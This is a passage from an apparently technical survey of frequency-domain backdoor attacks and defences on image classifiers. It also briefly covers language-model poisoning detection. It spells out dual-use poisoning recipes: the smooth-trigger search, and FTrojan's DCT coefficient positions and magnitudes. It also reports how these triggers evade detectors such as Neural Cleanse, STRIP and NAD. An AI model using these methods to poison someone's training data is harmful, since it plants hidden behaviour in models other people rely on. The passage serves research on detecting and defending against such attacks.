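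A defender can do better by counting the flagged images under each label. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) points out that the relevant quantity is the poisoned share of the target class. If the class originally made up a share $q$ of the data and the poisoning rate is $p$, that share is $p/(q+p)$. In CIFAR-10 at 1% poisoning it is 9%, because all the poisoned images carry the same label. The detector would flag about 605 images in the target class and about 114 in each of the others, so the target class would stand out, and 81% of the images flagged there would be poisoned. The calculation assumes that clean images of every class raise false alarms equally often, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It also fails if the attacker uses many target labels, as Gu and colleagues did when they relabelled every marked digit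 as the next one up.

### Moving the detector to other images

The detector learns what clean spectra look like in one dataset, and clean spectra differ between datasets. Zeng and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 detector on traffic signs without adjusting it. It flagged 99.2% of the poisoned images, slightly more than the detector trained on traffic signs did, but it also flagged 63% of the clean ones. If 1% of the images were poisoned, fewer than 2% of the flagged images would be poisoned, which is hardly better than picking images at random.

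They then assumed that the defender had 100 clean signs, made an altered copy of each, and briefly continued training the detector on those 200 images. The false-positive rate dropped from 63% to 17%, not far above the 12% of the detector trained on signs from the start. (The accuracy reported for one trigger, the natural-image patch, implies a false-positive rate of 9% and is probably a misprint.) Detection stayed at 96% or higher for every trigger except the Hello Kitty blend, where it fell from 96% to 46%. Zeng and colleagues attributed this to the large difference between the two data sets.

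The set of Chinese traffic signs was too small to train a good detector, so Zeng and colleagues used it only for testing, which made it a harder test.

| Detector trained on | Clean signs flagged, untuned | After tuning on 100 clean images |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 71% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76% | 25% |
| Both | 61% | 29% |

The tuned detectors still flagged at least 84% of the images with each trigger, and mostly well over 90%. Zeng and colleagues suspected that a detector transfers better if it has seen more training images, and took the results from the combined set as confirmation. The false-positive rates support this only before tuning, because after tuning the detector trained on CIFAR-10 alone raised fewer false alarms than the one trained on both sets.

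Tuning the detector on 100 trustworthy images recovers most of its lost performance. Even with a 17% false-positive rate, only about one flagged image in 18 would be poisoned if the attacker had poisoned 1% of the set. The defender also has to know that the detector needs tuning and be sure that the 100 images are clean. Zeng and colleagues' headline figure comes from detectors trained on the same kind of images as the test set.

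### Later detectors that use only the image's spectrum

Yin and colleagues tested a version of the detector against newer attacks, on GTSRB and on a set of animal photographs 128 pixels wide. It flagged more than 98% of the images from BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels, and from ISSBA, which hides its trigger with a neural network built for concealing messages in pictures. It flagged only 6% and 4% of the images with WaNet's warp. On GTSRB, it flagged 1.46% of the images with Yin and colleagues' own trigger, which changes a few cosine coefficients, and 1.46% of clean images. Zeng and colleagues' results imply a false-positive rate about eight times as high on the same data set, so the two detectors evidently differ. If Yin and colleagues trained theirs on real triggers, as their description suggests, the comparison is weak evidence about the original.

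An appendix to *LADDER* (2024), a paper mainly about an attack, describes a detector that needs no training. It relies on the rule that power in photographs falls as $1/f^2$, which gives a straight line with slope −2 on log-log axes. The defender squares an image's DCT coefficients, averages the squares over coefficients equally far from the top left corner and over the three colour channels, and fits a line to the logarithms. A trigger that adds high frequencies should make the line less steep.

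The average slope over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images shifts in this direction for every attack in the test. It was −1.89 for clean images, compared with −1.69 for BadNets, −1.76 for blends and −1.59 for the stripes of SIG. But the slopes of individual images have a standard deviation of about 0.38, which is larger than any of these shifts. If the slopes follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 5% of clean images would flag only about 13% of those with a BadNets square. Given one clean and one poisoned image, comparing their slopes would identify the poisoned one about 65% of the time for BadNets, 72% for SIG and 55% for *LADDER*'s own trigger. *LADDER* calls the slope a feasible indicator, but as with the averaged heatmaps, this holds only for large groups of images. The weakness is unsurprising because the method reduces 3,072 coefficients to one number, while the detector of Zeng and colleagues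 can weigh each coefficient separately.

The paper on FTrojan, an attack that writes its trigger into cosine coefficients, included another attempt at anomaly detection. *Don't FREAK Out* (2023) reports that this detector failed to find the backdoor. It proposes FREAK instead, which measures how strongly the trained network reacts to each frequency and so needs the network as well as the image.

Much of the newer work also examines the network rather than the image. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines the DCT with unsupervised clustering, which sorts data into groups without labelled examples, and applies it to language models that several organisations train together. For each training text, it computes the gradient, the change in the model's weights that training on the text would make, then transforms the gradients with the DCT and clusters the results. This found 92%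 to 100% of the poisoned texts. If defenders clustered image spectra in the same way, they would not need the five artificial alterations, but the method may not work as well. A gradient reflects the label as well as the input, and poisoned examples stand out because they map many different inputs to one output. An image's spectrum contains no trace of its label, so the clusters might only separate busy pictures from plain ones.

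Researchers also don't routinely check the spectrum when they test how well an attack hides. In an October 2026 comparison of ten attacks, Tajalli and colleagues used ten measures of how much a trigger changes the image, including PSNR and several measures of perceived similarity. Only one of these measures, an image fingerprint called pHash, normally uses the spectrum, and it keeps just the lowest frequencies, so it would miss high-frequency artifacts.

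## A smooth trigger built without high-frequency traces

The DCT detector relies on excess energy at high frequencies, so an attacker who knows about it will look for a trigger without that excess. Zeng and colleagues built one, which they call a smooth trigger, to see whether it would still plant a backdoor and how a defender could detect it. They first passed random patches and pieces of photographs through a low-pass filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The filtered patterns made poor triggers, so they searched for a better one.

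### The optimisation problem

The attacker wants a pattern $\delta$ that sends images to the target label $t$ in a network trained on images carrying that same pattern. Zeng and colleagues write this as

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i L\big(f_{\theta_p}(x_i+\delta),t\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(\delta;g),$$

where $\theta_p$ stands, as in the background section, for the weights that training on the poisoned data produces, now with $T(x)=x+\delta$. The term $\Omega$, which Zeng and colleagues took from an earlier method called SmoothFool, measures how rough $\delta$ is, given a low-pass filter $g$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the roughness counts. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.

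The problem has two levels because changing $\delta$ changes the training set, and therefore the network in which $\delta$ has to work. Testing one candidate properly requires training a network from scratch, which is too slow to do thousands of times.

Zeng and colleagues therefore simplified the problem. They dropped the roughness penalty and required the trigger to be the output of the filter, $r=\delta*g$. The poisoned image is then $x'=M(x+\lambda r)$, where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the trigger and $M$ is a min-max scaler. In its usual form, the scaler shifts and stretches the pixel values to fill the allowed range:

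$$M(z)=\frac{z-\min z}{\max z-\min z}.$$

Other attacks clip the values that fall outside the range. Zeng and colleagues chose rescaling because it preserves the relative differences between the trigger's pixels. They don't mention that rescaling also suits a smooth trigger because, unlike clipping, it cannot introduce new frequencies. It changes the average brightness and multiplies every other DCT coefficient by the same factor.

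Scaling each image separately also changes images that were already within the range. A hazy photograph with values from 0.3 to 0.7 ends up with 2.5 times its original contrast even if the trigger is zero. The extra contrast becomes part of the trigger, and a detector might notice it.

### The search

The algorithm starts with a blank trigger, a random target label and a network already trained on clean images. It then repeats these steps:

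1. Apply the current trigger to a training image. If the network does not already output the target label, compute how each pixel should change to make that label more likely (the negative gradient of the loss).
2. Pass this change through the low-pass filter, add it to the trigger, and filter the whole trigger again.
3. After going through all the images, apply the trigger to a sample of them and find the most common wrong label. This becomes the new target label.
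4. Keep the trigger if it causes more errors than the best one so far, and stop once the error rate reaches a preset level.

Zeng and colleagues filter at every step because gradients produce isolated spikes that would quickly break a smoothness limit. The effect accumulates. For example, a filter with weights ¼, ½, ¼ halves the amplitude of a pattern that repeats every four pixels, and ten passes leave 0.1% of it. Ten passes leave 21% of a pattern that repeats every eight pixels and 68% of one that repeats every sixteen. They may have used a different filter, but the changes computed from early images will still survive mainly at the lowest frequencies.

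Choosing the most common wrong label makes the attack stronger, because a single pattern that misleads a network on many images tends to push them towards the same few labels. However, the attacker can no longer choose the target freely. On GTSRB, the search selected label 1, the 30 km/h speed limit.

The algorithm never retrains the network, so it leaves out the second level of the original problem. It finds a smooth pattern that misleads a network trained only on clean data, and Zeng and colleagues assume that this pattern will also make a good trigger. The search requires a trained network for the same task, and in their experiments this network had the same design as the one they later poisoned. An attacker who can't compute gradients needs another method, such as the evolutionary search in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*.

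### Attack results

Zeng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set and trained a small convolutional network on it. The table compares the smooth trigger with the average over five patterns that they had only filtered.

| | Clean accuracy without poisoning | Clean accuracy after poisoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smooth trigger | 85.50% | 84.54% | 97.25% |
| CIFAR-10, filtered patterns | 85.50% | 76.29% | 75.54% |
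| GTSRB, smooth trigger | 97.45% | 97.42% | 97.86% |

The filtered patterns also lowered clean accuracy by nine points, enough for a victim to notice. One likely reason is that a blurred piece of a photograph looks like ordinary image content, so the network misclassifies some clean images as if they contained the trigger.

Later tests by other researchers gave mixed results. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports a 97.29% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with a larger network and only 5% poisoning. The backdoor was also hard to remove. The success rate was still 96% after retraining on a small clean set, 69% after fine-pruning and 54% after Neural Cleanse, though the paper's own method reduced it to 4%. On GTSRB with a VGG19 network, however, the rate was 0.42% before any defence, so the trigger evidently does not work on every network.

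The trigger can still be visible to people even though it has no high-frequency artifacts. Zeng and colleagues magnified it five times in their figures, which suggests that it is faint, but Hammoud and Ghanem describe their triggers as "smooth but visible". In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that the method restricts the trigger's frequencies but not how much it changes the image.

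### Retraining the detector

The DCT detector trained on GTSRB flagged only 55.31% of the images with the smooth trigger, compared with at least 92% for every older trigger. Zeng and colleagues also give its F1 score, 0.664, which combines the detection rate $D$ with the share of flagged images that are poisoned. If half of the test images were poisoned, as in their other tests, the false-positive rate is

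$$F=\frac{2D}{F_1}-1-D,$$

which comes to 11%. The detector therefore flagged smooth-triggered images about five times as often as clean ones, although their average spectrum looked natural. It may have learned more than high-frequency artifacts, because two of the five alterations in its training, shadows and faint blends, mostly change low frequencies. The contrast added by the min-max scaler may also have given some images away.

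Zeng and colleagues then trained the detector further on images with the smooth trigger. The detection rate on GTSRB rose to 85.53% and the F1 score to 0.8628, which implies a false-positive rate of 13%. Rejecting flagged images at test time reduced the attack success rate from 97.86% to 40.97% with the original detector and to 13.27% with the further-trained one.

They report a further drop, to 13.03%, when they also used the detector on the training set. If that figure combines both uses, filtering the training set achieved almost nothing. At 10% poisoning, the images the detector missed would still make up nearly 2% of the remaining training set, apparently enough to plant the backdoor.

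On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues first tuned the detector on images with one of the ordinary filtered patterns. It identified that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but failed on the other filtered patterns and on the smooth trigger. They then tuned it for one epoch (one pass through the data) on 10,000 clean images and 10,000 with the smooth trigger. Its accuracy on the smooth trigger was lower, at 82.49%, but it caught an average of 89.37% of the images with filtered patterns it had never seen.

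Zeng and colleagues explain this by distance. They measured how far images with each kind of trigger lay from a typical clean image inside the detector, and images with the smooth trigger were the closest. A boundary that separates these from clean images should also put images with more distant triggers on the poisoned side. Images with an ordinary filtered pattern are easier to separate, so the detector can succeed by memorising a few coefficients specific to that pattern.

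The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because direction matters as well as distance. Two triggers can be equally far from the clean images in different directions, so a boundary that separates one from the clean images may not separate the other.

Tuning also made the detector flag more clean images. Rejecting flagged images reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97.25% to 19.72%, so the detector must have caught about 80% of the images with the smooth trigger. Combined with its accuracy of 82.49%, this implies that it flagged roughly 15% of clean images, about six times the 2.3% it flagged before tuning. Its 89% detection rate on unseen filtered patterns is still far better than chance. Those patterns were all simple filtered ones, so the experiment shows that tuning on a strong smooth trigger helps against weaker ones, but it doesn't test a second optimised trigger made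 with a different filter or network.

### A detector that ranked networks backwards

Zeng and colleagues also tested Meta Neural Analysis, a 2019 defence that inspects whole networks. It trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored networks, then uses it to give each new network a suspicion score. On networks with the smooth trigger, it had an AUROC of 0.0776.

An AUC of 0.078 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In 92% of pairs of one clean and one backdoored network, the defence rated the clean one as more suspicious, so reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.922. The defence was therefore detecting a strong difference between the two groups but scoring it in the wrong direction. It had learned what networks with other triggers look like, and networks with the smooth trigger apparently differ from clean ones in the opposite way.

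A defender can't simply reverse the score, because networks with the older kinds of backdoor would then look clean. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores might work.

Zeng and colleagues instead upgraded the defence to account for smooth triggers and got an AUC of 0.694. They present this as an improvement, and the ranking is now in the right direction, but the upgraded score separates backdoored from clean networks less well than the original score would if its ranking were reversed. Its accuracy was 42.85%, which is worse than guessing if half of the networks were backdoored, so the threshold was probably wrong too. They don't give the number of networks tested, and with only a few, an AUC can be far from 0.5 by chance.

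### Why the network learns the trigger so quickly

On CIFAR-10, the smooth trigger reached an attack success rate of about 95% within the first epoch, while training accuracy was still below 30%. On GTSRB, its success rate passed 90% after one epoch. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the trigger contains features that are easier for a network to pick up.

The CIFAR-10 figures are not conclusive. With 10% of the training set poisoned, about a fifth of all training images carry the target label. A network that gave this label to every image would have a training accuracy of about 20% and an attack success rate of 100% without having learned the trigger. A separate count of clean images wrongly given the target label would show whether this happened. However, training with the filtered patterns used the same labels and took more epochs, so the smooth trigger probably did have an advantage.

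Spectral bias gives no reason to expect this advantage. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes spectral bias as the tendency of deep networks to learn the low-frequency components of a target function much faster than the high-frequency ones. Here the target function maps images to labels, and it is low-frequency if its output changes slowly as the image changes. Two triggers with the same PSNR, one smooth and one rough, move an image equally far in pixel space, so the network has to switch labels over the same distance for both. Spectral bias therefore favours strong triggers over weak ones, but it doesn't favour a smooth trigger over a rough one of the same strength.

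Some evidence does concern image frequencies. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) cites experiments in which convolutional networks learning to reproduce a noisy picture fitted the low spatial frequencies first, so the picture appeared before the noise. Classification is a different task, though, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites studies in which high-frequency content was more informative than low-frequency content on CIFAR-10.

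Studies of backdoors in language models use the first meaning of frequency. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) found that the rule linking a trigger to its output is a lower-frequency function than the normal task, and language models learn it faster. Zhao and colleagues connect this with the backdoor's many-to-one mapping, which any backdoor with a single target label has, even if its trigger is rough.

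Wu and colleagues found the same effect in image classifiers, which learned blended triggers and the stripes of SIG faster than they learned clean images. The classifiers did not learn the BadNets patch faster, possibly because it was too small to survive the random changes that training makes to each image. Wu and colleagues attribute the speed to the label that poisoned images share, which makes their gradients point in similar directions. They did not measure how fast the smooth trigger was learned.

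The most direct test of how image frequency affects backdoors goes against the low-frequency explanation. In *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*, Rao, Wang and Liu (2024) used fixed random noise in either the low or the high DCT coefficients as the trigger. High-frequency noise worked at an intensity of 0.06. Low-frequency noise needed 0.8, about 13 times as much, and was still less effective. Rao and colleagues agree that networks learn low frequencies first on clean images, but attribute this to the labels, which depend mostly on low-frequency content. A poisoned image's label has nothing to do with its content, so the preference disappears.

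In *FreqDoor* (2026), an attack on models that process both images and text, the low-frequency part of the trigger activated the backdoor in one model 50.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the high-frequency part. This seems to point the other way, but the low-frequency part changed the image about 70 times as much in squared terms (its PSNR was 29 decibels, compared with 48 for the high-frequency part). The model had also already learned the backdoor, so the test provides no evidence about learning speed.

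The search itself is a better explanation for the smooth trigger's speed, because it selects patterns that already push a clean network towards the target label. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how much this can matter in a simplified model with two classes of normally distributed data. Without any poisoning, the attack success rate is

$$\Phi(-S-\alpha T\rho),$$

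where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $S$ measures how well separated the classes are, $\alpha T$ is the size of the trigger relative to the ordinary variation in the data, and $\rho$ is its alignment with the difference between the classes. If $S=2$, a clean classifier is 97.7% accurate. A trigger unrelated to the classes ($\rho=0$) succeeds 2.3% of the time. A trigger with $\alpha T=4$ that points straight at the target class ($\rho=-1$) succeeds 97.7% of the time, although nobody has poisoned anything. Seddik and Seddik do not count this as a backdoor.

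A network trained on data poisoned with such a trigger only has to strengthen features it would learn anyway. This would explain why networks learned the smooth trigger faster than the filtered patterns, which were also smooth. It could also explain the failure on VGG19, if the pattern did not match the features that network learned. Zeng and colleagues do not report how often the finished trigger misleads a clean network, so it isn't clear how much of the 97.25% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 comes from the poisoning.

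## FTrojan: a trigger written into fixed cosine components

FTrojan, introduced by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) in *An Invisible Black-Box Backdoor Attack Through Frequency Domain*, adds a fixed number to the same two DCT coefficients in every poisoned image. (These are not the Wang and Yao who wrote *Neural Cleanse*.) Unlike making a smooth trigger, the attack requires no trained network or long search, and it suits an attacker who can only poison the training data.

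FTrojan puts its trigger in the frequency domain because a trigger drawn in pixels has to stand out for a network to learn it, which tends to make it visible to people too. A small change to one frequency coefficient spreads thinly over the whole image, and earlier research suggested that convolutional networks could still learn it.

### Poisoning an image

The attacker does the following:

1. Convert the image from red, green and blue to the brightness channel $Y$ and the colour channels $U$ and $V$.
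2. Cut $U$ and $V$ into blocks of 32×32 pixels and apply the DCT to each block. A CIFAR-10 image is a single block, and a photograph 224 pixels wide has 49.
3. In every block of both channels, add a fixed amount to the coefficients at (15,15) and (31,31). The amount is 30 for small images and 50 for large ones.
4. Apply the inverse DCT, convert back to red, green and blue, and change the label to the target.

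Every conversion is linear, so apart from rounding and clipping, the result is the same as adding one fixed, faint picture to every image, which the attacker computes once. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could print this picture on a nearly transparent film and stick it on a real object, but they report no test of this. It would be difficult because the pattern at (31,31) changes sign from one pixel to the next, so a camera would have to line up with the film to within a pixel.

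The coefficient at (15,15) belongs to a wave that repeats about every four pixels across and down the block. The one at (31,31) belongs to the highest-frequency wave, a fine checkerboard that is strongest in the middle of the block and fades towards the edges.

Wang and colleagues chose one middle and one high frequency so that each would offset the other's weakness. People hardly notice a change at (31,31), but blurring removes nearly all of it. A change at (15,15) is easier to see but survives blurring better. A filter with weights ¼, ½, ¼ in both directions keeps 30% of the amplitude at (15,15) and almost none at (31,31).

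Pairing the two frequencies protects the backdoor only if the network learns to respond to the middle frequency alone. The two always appear together in the training images, so the network could rely on the checkerboard and ignore the middle frequency. Wang and colleagues report filter tests only for the pair, so their results don't show how much the middle frequency helps.

### How much the image changes

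Adding $c$ to one coefficient of an orthonormal $N\times N$ DCT, with both frequencies above zero, changes the pixel at $(x,y)$ by

$$\Delta g_{x,y}=c\cdot\frac{2}{N}\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\big(x+\tfrac12\big)k_x\Big]\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\big(y+\tfrac12\big)k_y\Big].$$

The cosines never exceed 1, so with $c=30$ and $N=32$, changing one coefficient shifts each pixel in that channel by at most 30/16, or about 1.9 levels out of 255. Changing two coefficients shifts each pixel by less than 4 levels.

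The squares of two changes of 30 add up to 1,800. Over 1,024 pixels, that is a mean squared difference of 1.76, which gives a PSNR of 45.7 decibels. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021), the longer preprint of the same work, reports 45.7 on CIFAR-10 for a version that puts the trigger directly into red, green and blue. The match shows that the experiments used the orthonormal transform, although the printed formula has a factor of $2/\sqrt N$ where it should have $\sqrt{2/N}$.

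The default version, with the trigger in $U$ and $V$, has a reported PSNR of 40.9 decibels, a typical difference of 2.3 levels per pixel. Most of the gap between the calculated and reported PSNR comes from converting back to red, green and blue. If $U$ and $V$ both change by $p$, the formulas in the background section change red by $1.14p$, green by $-0.98p$ and blue by $2.03p$. This multiplies the mean squared difference by 2.13 and lowers the calculated PSNR to 42.4. Rounding to whole numbers probably explains much of the remaining 1.5 decibels, because the calculation fits better when the change is larger. With blocks of 8×8 pixels, the same magnitude moves each pixel four times as far, and the calculation gives 30.4 decibels. The preprint reports 30.3 on CIFAR-10 and 30.4 on GTSRB.

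Those figures also contradict the preprint's remark that block size makes little difference to image quality, because a gap of ten decibels is a tenfold difference in squared change.

### Attack results

Wang and colleagues tested the attack at a poisoning rate of 5% on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10, 16 classes of ImageNet and 60 faces from PubFig. For the default version, they report an average attack success rate of 98.78% and an average loss of 0.56 percentage points of clean accuracy. These figures match the average over every variant they tried, while their table gives slightly different numbers for the default version.

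| Channels and frequencies | Attack success rate, average | Clean accuracy lost, average | PSNR on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ and $V$, both frequencies (default) | 99.7% | 0.71 points | 40.9 |
| $U$ and $V$, (15,15) only | 99.1% | 0.40 points | 43.5 |
| $U$ and $V$, (31,31) only | 99.6% | 0.58 points | 43.5 |
| $Y$, $U$ and $V$, both frequencies | 99.4% | 0.66 points | 36.5 |
| Red, green and blue, both frequencies | 95.7% | 0.47 points | 45.7 |

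The last two averages leave out the digits, which have only one channel.

Wang and colleagues write that the red, green and blue version gives lower image quality, but it has the highest PSNR in the table. A higher PSNR doesn't mean that a trigger is harder to see, because adding the same pattern to all three channels changes only brightness, to which the eye is most sensitive, while a change in $U$ and $V$ leaves brightness alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the red, green and blue version works less well because frequencies are "more messy" in those channels. A simpler explanation is that its trigger is weaker, since it changes the blue coefficients by 30 and the default version changes them by 61.

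The preprint also moved the trigger to other positions.

| Position | Attack success rate, CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| (2,6) | 84.2% | 81.5% |
| (4,4) | 70.9% | 44.7% |
| (8,8) | 13.7% | 77.1% |
| (8,20) | 96.9% | 94.6% |
| (12,12) | 90.4% | 96.7% |
| (12,16) | 99.4% | 91.8% |
| (20,20) | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| (24,24) | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| (28,28) | 99.9% | 98.7% |

The trigger works worst at low frequencies. Photographs have most of their variation there, so an added 30 is harder for the network to distinguish from ordinary content. Consistent with this, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.5 to 4.3 points at the three lowest positions and by at most 1.6 elsewhere. Rao and colleagues later found that low-frequency noise had to be about 13 times as strong, which also fits. Neither result explains why (8,8) did so much worse than (4,4) on CIFAR-10, though a single unlucky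 training run might.

The attack needs few poisoned images. On CIFAR-10 a poisoning rate of 0.1% gave a high success rate, and 1% was enough on GTSRB. On large photographs the attacker can also leave most of the image unchanged. With the trigger in 9 of the 49 blocks, the success rate was 90.6% on ImageNet and 99.9% on PubFig, but with 4 blocks it fell to 15.5% and 9.6%.

FTrojan also has a clean-label version, in which the attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. The network can predict the labels of these images from their content, so it may not learn the trigger. Wang and colleagues therefore first distorted each image to make its content harder to recognise, and raised the trigger magnitude from 30 to 50. The success rate on CIFAR-10 was 97.7% with both frequencies, 94.9% with (31,31) alone and 53.3% with (15,15)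 alone.

In a comparison on CIFAR-10, FTrojan reached an attack success rate of 99.97% at a PSNR of 40.9 decibels, compared with 94.8% at 23.8 for a white 4×4 square and 95.8% at 25.2 for the stripes of SIG. The gain in PSNR is large, but the square may not have been a strong baseline, because Tajalli and colleagues got 100% from BadNets with a far lower poisoning rate.

### Defences that expect a small patch

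Wang and colleagues then ran standard defences on backdoored networks.

| Defence and measure | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse: anomaly index, clean network | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Neural Cleanse: anomaly index, backdoored network | 1.62 | 1.85 |
| STRIP: poisoned images flagged | 2.0% | 22.6% |
| STRIP: clean images flagged | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| Februus: attack success rate, before and after | 88.6%, 72.8% | 99.6%, 76.7% |
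| Februus: clean accuracy, before and after | 97.6%, 22.2% | 86.4%, 10.6% |
| NAD: attack success rate, before and after | 98.5%, 98.2% | 99.8%, 99.4% |
| NAD: clean accuracy, before and after | 96.5%, 96.3% | 81.1%, 78.2% |

FTrojan's trigger changes nearly every pixel by one or two intensity levels, so Neural Cleanse finds no small patch that reproduces it, and its anomaly index stays below the usual threshold of 2. However, the index rose in both cases, and 1.85 is close to the threshold, so testing one network per data set is weak evidence that Neural Cleanse always fails against FTrojan.

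Februus assumes that the trigger sits away from the centre of the image. It uses Grad-CAM to find the region that contributed most to the prediction, cuts it out and fills the hole with a GAN. FTrojan leaves no separate region to find. The heat maps for poisoned images resemble those for clean ones but cover a somewhat larger area, so Februus cuts out much of the picture. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops to 10.6%, about the level of guessing. The remaining attack success rate of 76.7% is therefore hard to interpret, because a network that gave the target label to three quarters of all damaged images, with or without a trigger, would produce both numbers.

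A fifth defence, ABS, looks for single neurons that push the network towards one label. It scored zero on both the clean and the backdoored network. Wang and colleagues think it failed because a pattern spread over the whole image affects many neurons, but they did not test their copy of ABS on a simpler trigger to check that it could detect one.

STRIP and NAD don't depend on the trigger being a small patch, so their failure needs another explanation. STRIP probably fails because blending images makes the trigger too weak. The DCT is linear, so averaging two images leaves the trigger in place at half strength, at frequencies where the second image has little content of its own, and in the preprint, the attack worked only above a certain magnitude. This is more likely than Wang and colleagues' explanation that blending changes the spectrum dramatically and so disables the trigger.

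Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the network on a small set of clean images while a second network, the teacher, guides its intermediate layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a faint trigger barely changes the network's weights, which leaves NAD little to correct, but they did not measure the weights.

### Filters and anomaly detection

Wang and colleagues also built two defences that target the frequency domain. One smooths the training images with a filter before training. They tried a Gaussian filter, which blurs everything equally, a Wiener filter, which blurs less where the image has detail, and BM3D, which finds similar patches within an image and removes noise from them together.

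| Filter | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy lost | CIFAR-10: attack success rate | GTSRB: clean accuracy lost | GTSRB: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.97% | – | 99.25% |
| Gaussian, 3×3 | 17.4 points | 26.4% | 6.4 points | 8.5% |
| Gaussian, 5×5 | 33.9 points | 19.5% | 8.0 points | 6.4% |
| Wiener, 3×3 | 16.9 points | 9.2% | 4.3 points | 3.5% |
| Wiener, 5×5 | 26.1 points | 5.8% | 7.4 points | 3.1% |
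| BM3D, σ = 0.5 | 4.8 points | 15.8% | 4.9 points | 4.4% |
| BM3D, σ = 1.0 | 5.7 points | 19.3% | 5.7 points | 10.8% |

*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* concludes that the filters force a trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is fair for the Gaussian and Wiener filters on CIFAR-10, but BM3D looks like a usable defence, since it removes most of the backdoor while lowering accuracy by about five points. All these tests may also overstate the accuracy loss, because the paper describes filtering the training data but doesn't mention filtering the test images. A network trained only on blurred images will do badly on sharp ones, and a defender could avoid this by filtering both sets. The paper on LFBA, an attack confined to low frequencies, later tested FTrojan against filters again and added JPEG compression.

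The other defence looks for outliers. Wang and colleagues transformed all the training images to the frequency domain, normalised the coefficients, and used three general-purpose anomaly detectors to rank the images by how unusual they were. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, 5% to 6% of the top-ranked images were poisoned, about what a random ranking would give.

This result reflects the detectors more than the trigger. If the normalisation divides each coefficient by its standard deviation over the whole training set, the poisoned images increase that standard deviation. Even a very strong trigger in 5% of the images then puts their triggered coefficients only 4.4 standard deviations above the average. The trigger changes six coefficients, two in each colour channel, and each contributes about 19 when squared, for a total of 114. The squares of all 3,072 coefficients in an image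 add up to 3,072 on average, so the trigger raises the total by about 4%. The difference between a picture of leaves and a picture of sky is probably much larger, so a detector that weighs all coefficients together will mostly flag highly detailed pictures.

### Two spikes in the average

A defender can easily find the same trigger by examining each coefficient separately. Averaging signed coefficients across images doesn't cancel a fixed trigger, so the average spectrum of poisoned CIFAR-10 images has isolated spikes at (15,15) and (31,31), each about 61 high in the blue channel. A white square would instead slightly raise the whole high-frequency corner.

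The defender doesn't need to know which images are poisoned. At a 5% poisoning rate with a single target label, about a third of the images with that label in CIFAR-10 carry the trigger, so the class average would still have spikes of about 20 in blue, and the other nine classes would have none. Wang and colleagues did not try this. An attacker could counter this by varying the positions from image to image or by using many target labels, though varying the positions would make the trigger harder for the network to learn.

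Later tests on FTrojan give mixed results, partly because they cover different versions of it. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) trained a linear detector on Fourier amplitudes and tested it on a version of FTrojan reworked for compressed images, whose trigger differs from image to image. The detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on poisoned and on clean images) was 58.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper warns that this result doesn't rule out better detectors. *Don't FREAK Out* reports that FREAK, which also examines the trained network, caught 99.80% of FTrojan images with 4.29% false positives.

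### The same trigger without labels

FTrojan's attacker normally relabels the poisoned images, which is impossible when the training data has no labels. In self-supervised learning, an encoder network first learns from unlabelled images. A common method, contrastive learning, randomly crops, flips and recolours each image to make two different copies, then trains the encoder to give both copies similar features. The model's owner then trains a small classifier on those features with a modest number of labelled images.

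Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, attacked this process with a method called CTRL. It uses the same two frequencies, 15 and 31, in two colour channels much like $U$ and $V$, and poisons only images of the target class. If the encoder's features for a poisoned image $x_*$ are a mixture of features of the picture $x$ and of the trigger $r$,

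$$f(x_*)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r),$$

then matching two copies of the image (the second marked with +) means increasing

$$(1-\alpha)^2f(x)^{\top}f(x^+)+\alpha^2f(r)^{\top}f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^{\top}f(r^+)+f(r)^{\top}f(x^+)\big].$$

The last term pulls the trigger's features towards those of the target class, so at test time an image from another class ends up near the target class when the trigger is added. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ approaches zero when the trigger is very weak or very dominant. Consistent with this, the success rate rose to 100% and then fall to 0 as Li and colleagues increased the trigger's magnitude in both training and testing. In ordinary supervised training, the success rate rose and stayed high.

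The success rates below are for three contrastive methods at 1% poisoning, with a magnitude of 50 in the training images and 100 at test time.

| Data set | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

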